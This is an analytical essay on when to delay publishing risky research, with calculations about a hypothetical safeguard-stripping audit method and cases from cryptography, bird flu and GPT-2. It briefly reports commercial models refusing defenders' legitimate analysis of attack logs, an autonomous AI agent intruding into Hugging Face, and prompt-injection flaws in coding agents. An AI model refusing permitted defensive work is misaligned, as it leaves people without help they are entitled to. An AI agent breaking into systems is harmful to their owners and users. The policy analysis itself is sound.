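Testing first is still worth 8.0 benefit-months, because a lab that tests first misses the deadline. But waiting now results in a loss of 2.4 benefit-months instead of a gain of 5.6. The test is as informative as before, and its result is still worth 6.0 to a lab that waits, but the loss from postponement has grown from 0.4 to 8.4. Publishing immediately and testing first would be equally good if the rules added 7 benefit-months.

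The lab might avoid this choice by describing the method to the regulator in confidence. If the regulator then wrote the same rules but made them conditional on the method passing its test, the lab would keep the extra benefit while it waited, and testing first would again be ahead by 5.6. Much of the loss from withholding a finding arises because a few people need it by a certain date, and the holder can often tell them without publishing it.

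### The industrial revolution objection

Some critics think the appeal to option value proves too much. In February 2024, in the forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), Matthew Barnett asked why effective altruists had done so little to explore the case for accelerating AI. A commenter, emre kaplan, replied that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible and that people are still learning about it, so extra time to think and plan has value. In kaplan's view, making an excellent future 2 percent more likely would matter far more than reaching it ten years sooner.

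Barnett answered that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones. He took kaplan's argument to mean that people should generally delay large changes. He said the same reasoning would have favored delaying the industrial revolution and all sorts of social and moral progress.

Another commenter, Michael_PJ, replied that people at the time could not have used what they would have learned from a delay, but that delaying might have been right if they could have. He added that although the industrial revolution went well overall, this does not show that caution would have been the wrong attitude beforehand.

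Barnett's objection succeeds against a general policy of delaying anything large and permanent, but not against a delay with a specific question, a way for waiting to answer it, and someone who will act on the answer. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have run a two-month test of steam power between the invention and the factories. The lab with the audit method, however, can say which models it will test and which result would stop publication. Kaplan's argument falls somewhere in between. Kaplan relies on time to think and plan without specifying what people would learn, so the argument depends mostly on the assumed 2 percent.

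Even a delay meant to answer a clear question can do too much harm. Barnett noted in the same thread that people would die of old age while waiting for AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he bases his case for acceleration largely on benefits to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress. If someone dies because a delay held up a treatment, that loss is as permanent as any caused by moving too fast.

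### Who can stop a mistake

The lab can't undo the losses from waiting or the harm from publishing once they have happened, but waiting gives it more control over what happens next. If it waits and a test shows the method is harmless, it can publish that day and stop the losses. If it publishes and the method is harmful, it can't stop the harm that follows, most of which comes after the lab would have known the test result.

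This difference is greatest for downloadable weights and for methods that exploit a weakness nobody can repair. It is small for hosted access, where the developer can end most of the harm by switching the model off. Withholding can also be the harder choice to reverse, as with the regulator's deadline. Before assuming that publishing is harder to reverse, a lab should ask how it would stop the harm if it published and the test went badly, and what it could no longer achieve if it waited and the test went well.

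## What can be learned while a finding stays private?

The lab's two-month test of the audit method is meant only to find out whether a variant strips the safeguards from downloadable models. The holder of a risky finding is usually unsure about other things too, and waiting helps with some of them much more than with others.

| What the holder does not know | How to find out in private | What may show only after release |
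|---|---|---|
| How severe the finding is | Repeat the work on more systems, or ask outside experts to check it | How far other people will improve it |
| Whether a defense exists | Build one with the people who would use it | Whether everyone else adopts it |
| How close others are | Watch what rivals publish, or ask trusted colleagues | Work that rivals are also keeping private |
| How people would misuse it | Pay testers to act as attackers | Which uses attract real attackers, and how many try |

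Researchers can learn about a risky finding passively, by waiting and testing in private, or actively, by releasing something and watching what happens. Passive learning is mostly enough to find out how severe the harm could be and how well defenses work. Horvitz's group, for example, did not have to publish its redesigned toxins to find out whether DNA companies could improve their screening software. Misuse is harder to study in private because paid testers are few and their goals differ from those of real attackers.

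A private test can be worth running even if it misses most of the harmful cases. Suppose the lab's test never raises a false alarm but detects only a share q of the cases in which publishing would do net harm. Testing first is then worth 2 + 6q benefit-months and publishing now is still worth 2.4, so the lab should test if q is above one in fifteen. If the test detects half of the harmful cases, testing first gains 2.6 benefit-months over publishing now. If the harm depends entirely on what strangers choose to do with the method, the lab learns nothing from the test, so q is zero and the two-month delay loses 0.4 benefit-months.

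Waiting also gives some evidence about how close others are, since each month that no one else publishes makes a close rival less likely. Suppose the lab thinks others are equally likely to take an average of two months or twenty months to publish the method. After two months in which no one publishes, the chance that they are close falls from 50% to 29%. If half of the people who find the method would also keep it private, the chance falls only to 39%. So if everyone in a field withholds risky findings, nobody can easily tell how many others have them.

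### Two weeks with the lattice papers

In November 2026 Anthropic used a short delay to have outsiders judge how severe a finding was. Its unreleased Claude models had produced several results about lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on the kind of cryptography behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As designers scale up that cryptography in a certain way, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than experts expected.

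Many people already depend on these standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the Chrome and Safari browsers support ML-KEM and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. A practical attack would have been serious once someone had a quantum computer large enough to run it.

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). That same day, the reviewers published their own statement under the name Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 members come from universities and industry and advise on how to disclose breaks in encryption. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had announced the group a day earlier and described it as independent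 of the company (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack currently needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of practical reach. Even a 302-digit number of quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of those standards.

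The two weeks also gave the reviewers time to prepare advice. They recommended that organizations continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. They told adopters to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to design systems in which they can quickly replace a broken scheme. Users of the standards learned about the attack and what to do about it on the same day. Without the review, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that the attack was impractical, in a week when rumors of broken encryption were already circulating.

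The review could not settle how much the attack will improve. CIRG expects improvements in the near future and says a key question is whether they will make real systems easier to break. A small group could hardly answer that in two weeks, since the improvements will probably come from researchers who had not seen the drafts. Ryan thought that working out the consequences for the standards would take "weeks or months", and noted that the US standards agency, NIST, had not yet commented. Publication brought in more people almost at once. Before the main paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of the new encryption were not really safe from quantum computers, although the attack was impractical. After reading the paper, he added in an update that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can remove one particular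 source of overhead (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

Aaronson also asked why Anthropic did not release the paper once rumors began to spread, given that it posed no imminent threat. His objection has some merit for the last few days of the delay, because the reviewers had had the drafts for twelve days by 28 November, when the Guardian reported the rumors. It is weaker for the delay as a whole, because on 16 November no outsider had yet confirmed that the attack was harmless in practice.

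The review could have option value only if a worse answer would have led Anthropic to act differently. It probably would have, since Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the separate cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December. The lattice papers did not change the practical advice. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), made on 2 December by eight companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft, still urged everyone to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible.

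### The bird flu papers

New information changed a publication decision in 2012. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review them.

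In December 2011, all 23 members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted to recommend that the journals leave out key parts of the research on H5N1 bird flu (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The journals would print the general conclusions, and the government would set up a secure way for researchers with a legitimate need to see the rest (*Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). The board members judged that the possible harm from full publication was unusually large and exceeded the benefits (Berns and Casadevall, 2012, *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*).

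The journals held the papers back. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results, and both teams then revised their papers. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some further clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's three main reasons. The revised papers did not appear to give anyone the means to do harm in the near term. New evidence about the virus in nature suggested that the results could improve surveillance and preparation for a pandemic. Withholding information that other countries might need could damage the international cooperation that this preparation depends on. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012),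 the board said that "the additional information changed the board's risk-benefit calculation".

The six dissenters had the same information but concluded that Fouchier's revised paper would directly enable misuse, and that health authorities were not equipped to gain most of its benefits soon. They also thought that focusing too much on the laboratory results might distract surveillance from more important changes in the wild virus. The four-month delay settled the question for Kawaoka's paper but only narrowed the disagreement over Fouchier's.

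Not everyone accepted that the new information explained the reversal. Kenneth Berns, a board member who had helped explain the first decision in print, told Holtcamp that redaction had proved unworkable because no good international system existed for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, alleged in a leaked letter that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. NIH replied that it had sought the most rigorous review of the revised papers and new data (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's advice in April. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) cited the papers' value for surveillance and the judgment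 that they did not appear to enable direct misuse.

If Berns was right, the board learned about institutions from the delay, not about the virus. In December it had chosen a compromise between publishing and withholding, and by March it knew that the compromise could not be carried out. A lab that plans to publish its audit method but share the code only with approved auditors could check in advance whether its plan is feasible by asking who will approve the auditors.

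The case also suggests that a delay can last longer than the learning requires. The majority changed its view partly because of a clearer account of experiments that the two teams had already finished in 2011. Questioning the authors closely might have produced that account within weeks, whereas the new evidence from the field had to be collected. Even Fouchier and Kawaoka were shocked that their teams had made some of the same discoveries, Fouchier said in a podcast that week, as CIDRAP News reported.

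### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to learn from use in 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2 in stages. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February it released only the smallest version, which had 117 million parameters. It released a version with 345 million in May, one with 762 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (OpenAI later corrected the three smaller figures to 124, 355 and 774 million.)

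During the nine months, OpenAI gave outside partners private access to the larger versions and watched what the public did with the smaller ones. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), described the findings from each approach.

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people how credible they found text by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The full model's small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, further trained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but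 considered it too unreliable to use alone.

The company found much less evidence about actual misuse. Through monitoring, it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, for instance for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. This is weak evidence that the full model was safe, because careful attackers would have been hard to detect, and those who had tried the smaller versions may have decided to wait for something better. A lack of observed misuse after the release of a weak version is little evidence about a stronger one unless both would attract the same people.

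Critics had said from the start that there was little to fear. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The absence of visible misuse is consistent with their view, but also with a real danger that the staged release reduced. OpenAI could have distinguished between these only by releasing the full model at once, which was the step it was trying to evaluate. The private measurements were more useful, because a jump in the Cornell scores between the last two versions would have weakened the critics' case and given OpenAI a reason to stop.

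A month after GPT-2's first release, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, held a dinner where researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company with a risky AI advance. The participants doubted that one company's review could prevent publication for good, because other labs might soon publish something similar. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that it may be better to ask what safeguards a delay leaves time for. GPT-2's delay produced a mediocre detector and some early research on propaganda. In the organizers' informal survey of 20 researchers, one group still favored openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups.

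### When only use can teach

The economists who first put a value on waiting assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Planners who leave a valley undisturbed can study its wildlife and learn how much people value it. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions*, pointed out that development can also produce information. A company that wants to know how much oil lies under a reserve may have to drill, so the prospect of learning can favor the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1987), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original result but agreed that it depends on where the information comes from.

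If only public use can reveal whether the audit method is harmful, the lab gains nothing by waiting. But if it publishes the full method, it may discover that this was a mistake when everyone already has the method and it can no longer do much about it. Learning from use therefore helps with the decision to publish only if the lab can start with part of the finding or withdraw it afterwards.

Two economic models of AI adoption differ on the same point. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, the industries using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. A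 technology that promises faster growth can deserve slower adoption, because damage in the model is proportional to the productivity gains.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by seeing AI in use, so slower adoption also means slower discovery. This generally favors faster adoption, because regulators can find and respond to problems sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption.

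In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that holds back gives up some productivity but still learns, while in Gans's it gives up the knowledge too. The lab's numbers can show how much this difference matters in a simpler setting than either model. Suppose the lab can release the audit method to a share of potential users, then to everyone once it knows the method is harmless. If time alone reveals whether the method is harmful, the lab knows after two months, whatever the share. If only use reveals it, the lab needs the equivalent of two months of use by everyone, so with a release to half the users it needs four months. The table gives the value of each release in benefit-months.

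| Share of users at first | Time reveals the harm, copies stay out | Use reveals the harm, copies stay out | Use reveals the harm, lab can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Half | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Everyone | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.4 |

When the lab learns about the harm simply by waiting, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a smaller release is better, and releasing nothing for two months is best, at 8.0. When the lab learns about the harm from use and can withdraw access, the largest release is best, as Gans's argument would suggest. A harmful method then does the same total damage before the lab discovers the harm, however few people have it at first, so a smaller release only delays the benefits. In the middle column, the lab also learns from use, but nobody can recall the copies. The lab then does best to start with about half of the users, because it learns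 too slowly from a smaller group, and a larger one leaves too many copies in circulation if the method is harmful.

Gans's argument therefore applies best when a company hosts the model and can switch it off, and when early harms are small and easy to see. It is much weaker if the first visible harm could be a catastrophe, because nobody could then react in time. It also requires monitoring, since faster release would teach a company little about misuse it can't detect, such as propaganda that readers think people wrote.

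When a finding can't be withdrawn after release, it is usually hard to find a part that is safe to release and still informative. A lab can seldom limit a published method to half of its users, because those users can pass it on. It can release a weaker version, as OpenAI did, but then it has to judge whether attackers who ignored the weak version would also ignore the strong one. The lab with the audit method could let a few dozen outside auditors use the method on a computer that the lab controls, and log what they try. The lab would learn about mistakes and unexpected uses, and could end access at any time. It would learn little about people who want to build weapons, because they would not apply for access.

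## What does waiting cost in lost safety work?

The lab assumed that if its audit method is harmless, each month of delay means losing one benefit-month. The loss comes from work that other people cannot do without the method. Auditors miss hidden behaviors they could have caught, and researchers do not start on better versions. Whether one benefit-month is a reasonable estimate depends on who those people are and what they would have done with the method.

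### Where the loss comes from

Most directly, waiting leaves weaknesses unfixed because people don't know about them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the three companies paid researchers who found flaws in their AI coding agents but published no warnings. They also didn't assign the flaws CVE numbers, the public catalog entries that security scanners look for, so people running older versions may never learn that they are exposed. Warnings could have helped other developers too, because the attacks exploit a weakness common to language models, which cannot reliably tell instructions from the material they are reading. In August 2026 researchers reported further critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic assigned a CVE number this time, but eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026)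 warned that organizations with similar default settings might still be at risk.

Follow-up research also has to wait. While Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the weaknesses, outside cryptographers cannot check how far they extend or look for a cheaper repair than replacing the affected systems. The companies told the US government about them "in recent months", according to The Korea Times' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in how data is protected* (2026), so outsiders may already be months behind. The loss would be greater if defenders had no newer standards to switch to.

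Secrecy can lead many people to do the same work. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*). People who report to a private list cannot see whether someone else has already reported the same bug. The project now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day" (Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs*).

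Meanwhile, officials make policy without the facts. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that the cryptographic discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Nobody has publicly named an affected algorithm, so officials the companies have not briefed must decide which systems to replace first without knowing which are weak. Bitcoin's developers have the same problem, since the companies have not said whether their findings affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

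The lab could share its finding in confidence, for example with its regulator. This works less well for research than for fixes and policy, because the person who would have improved the method may be someone the lab has never heard of.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a finding lets defenders start work, but it also informs attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines which side gains more.

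How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether they could use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Publishing a scientific insight mainly helps highly capable people, who can write the code themselves, while publishing ready-made code mainly helps people who can't.

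They ask the same two questions about defenders. They also ask how many additional people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that publication does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

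For ordinary software flaws, publishing is often better than waiting once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. AI researchers borrowed this reasoning during the debate over GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one-month delay common for software flaws.

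Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying the conclusion from computer security to AI, because people who misuse AI often exploit social habits that can't be patched like software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognize each other and would lose a lot if they stopped. Software that detects fake voices might require someone to monitor calls, and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles their detector had missed were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

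Their warning still applies, but the line between AI and software is less clear than it was in 2020. The flaws in coding agents are partly software flaws. A vendor can block a particular attack with an update, but the underlying confusion between instructions and data is much harder to remove. Software security has changed too. In a dispute over Linux bugs, the developer Greg Dahlman argued that language models have made finding flaws far easier without making patching them as easy (iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). If he is right, attackers are more likely to know about a flaw already, which favors publication, but defenders need more time to respond to each one, which favors delay. Asking how defenders would repair a particular weakness is more useful than asking whether it belongs to AI or to software.

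The audit method rates poorly on repair, because nobody can restore safeguards to a model on an attacker's own computer, but well on immediate use, because auditors can run it without waiting for a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only how publication affects deliberate misuse. It leaves out the effects on scientific progress, economic growth and public oversight of research, so a lab that used it alone would underestimate the losses from waiting.

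### Who waits longest for a substitute

Commey turns the question of who would get the knowledge anyway into a calculation.

Suppose a developer keeps a model private. Well-funded adversaries look for a substitute, for example by stealing one, building one or using a foreign release, and find it at a constant rate of λ_S a year. Their average wait is 1/λ_S years. Ordinary defenders find a substitute at the rate λ_D. A group that finds one after T years can use it from then on. If years further in the future count for less, at a discount rate ρ, the value of that access is

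∫ e^(−ρt) dt, from T to infinity, = e^(−ρT) / ρ

The wait T is random. For a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so the group's expected access while the developer withholds the model is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Since λ/(λ + ρ) increases with λ, the group that finds substitutes faster has more access. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D).

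Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data. With his discount rate of 0.35, immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. Withholding leaves adversaries with 2.09 and defenders with 1.90, reductions of 27% and 33%.

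He also asks what each group gains from release by a given date. After t years under restriction, a group still has no substitute with probability e^(−λt), and only then does release add anything. If q is how useful the model is to that group, release adds

q × e^(−λt)

After one year at the baseline rates, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute for the model. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders. But if it were five times as useful to adversaries, release could add more to them even if they found substitutes four times as fast as defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, and release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

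None of this shows that release is better. Withholding delays both groups, and a year of access for adversaries may do more harm than a year of access for defenders prevents. At the baseline rates, and counting only these two groups, withholding is still better if the harm done is more than about 1.24 times the harm prevented. Release also helps a third group, opportunists who would otherwise never find a substitute and who gain nearly the model's full usefulness, and nobody can recall the copies. When Commey adds these effects and the wider benefits of access, his baseline ranks a temporary defender-first window first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards and permanent control, in that order. Release with minimal restrictions comes last. The ranking depends on the assumptions. Permanent control is best in 8% of the cases he tried with narrow input ranges and in 32% with wider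 ones.

A case from July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its security team tried to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own computers. OpenAI later identified the main source of the intrusion as an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The case shows that defenders may officially have access to a model and still be unable to use it when they need it. As Commey notes, it does not show that releasing more models would have prevented the attack.

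The access result holds for findings whenever two groups would otherwise learn the same thing at different times, but the rates may be very different. Defenders can look for a substitute for a model they know exists, but they have no reason to look for a weakness they have never heard of, so λ_D may be close to zero. However, the holder of a finding can often brief the main defenders in an afternoon, which ends their wait. An outsider who publishes the finding ends the wait for both groups at once. If that happens once a year on average, it adds 1 to both rates and shrinks the adversaries' advantage from about 2.2 discounted months to 0.6.

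The length of the delay matters even more. Commey compares release with permanent withholding, but in a two-month delay, few people in either group would have found a substitute. At his baseline rates, adversaries lose an average of 1.85 months of use and defenders lose 1.89. A lab planning a short test can therefore largely ignore the difference in how quickly the two groups find substitutes, and should instead ask how much each group would do with the finding in those two months.

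### Patents kept secret in wartime

Historical evidence suggests that secrecy can slow later work. In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret, and the office issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War. In November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to measure how secrecy affected later invention.

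Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore could not just compare secret patents with others. He instead used the fact that the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only months. Orders on 1940 applications delayed the patent's publication by about two and a half years, and orders on 1945 applications caused no measurable delay.

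He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class to see whether any later patent, up to 1979, cited them. He accounted separately for patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed but left public, while secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. From this difference, he estimates that the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents reduced their chance of ever being cited by 12.9 points, with a margin of error from about 4 to 22 points. On average, 86% of patents were cited at least once.

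Gross found no such effect among firms with government research contracts, or in the full sample. One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. Gross did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, limited sharing can prevent much of the loss.

The loss was mostly temporary. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions that followed three or four years later, but the gap then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which inventors returned to the subject. But firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it through at least 1960, especially if they were small or had no government contract.

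Secrecy also limited the spread of the inventions, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the orders were ending. Gross could not determine whether the program reduced American invention as a whole.

Gross's results support the claim that withholding a finding delays the work that would build on it, but the size of the effect does not transfer easily to AI. The secrecy orders also withheld patent rights and kept inventors from selling their products, so firms lost money as well as information. Delaying a paper does not impose those losses on anyone. The secrecy also lasted much longer. If the loss were proportional to time, which Gross did not test, a two-month delay would reduce the chance of a citation by less than one percentage point. But inventors cited these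 patents for decades, whereas newer methods will replace the audit method in a year, so two months is a much larger part of its useful life. And if a finding is risky, some of the follow-on work lost to the delay would be undesirable.

### Estimating the monthly cost

To estimate the safety work lost to a delay, the lab can list who would use the method, what they would do with it, and how many months of use they would lose. It should count from when people would start using the method, not when they could first read about it. The lab could base its estimates on how quickly people took up its last comparable method, or ask a few likely users in confidence. The figures below are invented, for a method assumed to be harmless.

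| Who would use the method | For what | Good done per month of use | Months of use lost in a two-month delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Checking models before release | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Independent researchers | Building better audits | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Large developers | Checking models, for which they already have a similar tool | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulators | Enforcing audit rules that start in three months | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

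The total loss is 1.5 benefit-months, compared with the 2.0 that the lab assumed. Because there is a 20% chance that the method is harmful, the expected loss is 80% of that, or 1.2. Testing first therefore gains 7.2 − 1.2 = 6.0 benefit-months over publishing now. If the lab could safely give the small developers private access during the test, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 and the gain would rise to 6.8.

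These figures assume that the method is equally useful every month. If people build on it, it becomes more useful over time, and a delay then loses more benefit. Suppose the monthly benefit starts at zero and rises steadily to 2 after twelve months, so that the total is still 12. If the lab publishes two months late and newer methods still replace this one on the same date, the world loses the last two months of use, when the benefit is highest. The loss is 3.7 benefit-months instead of 2.0, and the gain from waiting falls from 5.6 to about 4.3.

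The lab may also be a poor judge of these numbers. Commey notes that a company that profits from restricting access, but does not bear the losses of outside defenders, may restrict too much, while one that gains customers or a technical standard from openness may release too much. He recommends that anyone who claims restriction gains time name the affected groups, list each group's other routes to the capability, and state what protection defenders can deploy and by when. Outsiders could then compare the claim with what happened.

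## How do leaks and lost credibility reduce the value of waiting?

When the lab calculated the value of waiting to publish its audit method, it assumed that the method would stay secret for as long as the lab wanted and that secrecy would not hurt its reputation. Both assumptions are less likely to hold once the lab has to warn someone.

People easily doubt a warning that comes without evidence, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, but a warning detailed enough to act on reveals part of the finding. If the lab told developers only that some downloadable models might be unsafe, few would postpone a release. If it named the models and said the problem was how they respond to hidden triggers, developers could hold those models back, but a skilled reader might reconstruct the variant that strips out safeguards.

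### How a secret gets out

Someone can steal an unpublished finding, or someone who knows about it can reveal it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials feared China might steal AI labs' work on breaking encryption. People can also reveal information without ill intent. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that clues to recent mathematical breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic appeared in employees' vague social media posts and in researchers' claims to have seen the results.

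Competitors may also guess that a group has found something if it often publishes on a subject and suddenly stops. On 30 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Readers could guess from the order that OpenAI thought its AI might solve such problems.

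Protective advice can reveal a secret too, because people who learn which locks to change also learn which locks are weak.

Strict access controls help prevent leaks through theft and talk, but not through inference. A lab can delay every paper on a subject by the same amount, risky or not, so that its silences reveal less, although harmless papers then come out late. It can also make its advice less revealing by telling people to replace more than they need to, but this gives defenders unnecessary work.

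### The encryption warning of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the labs had been talking privately with the US government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. He reports that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

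A lab that confides in a government gains powerful help in warning people, but it no longer decides alone when the news comes out. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government networks and also breaks foreign codes, urged the operators of those networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI released their joint statement three days later. They named no algorithm in it and said they had consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when.

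### Reading the advisory

Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, published a guess at the target. He had no inside information and reasoned from the published text. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic curve cryptography protects data with a hard arithmetic problem about points on a curve, and the 256-bit versions are the common ones.

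1. The NSA told operators to look for methods outside its approved lists and gave examples, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones. That covers the 256-bit curves without naming them.
2. Another of the examples was a specialized kind of cryptography that mostly uses curves of about the same strength.
3. The examples did not include RSA, the other main older method. The agency accepted RSA and one of the larger curves as stopgaps.
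4. The agency mentioned no advance in building quantum computers, so the new attack probably runs on ordinary ones.

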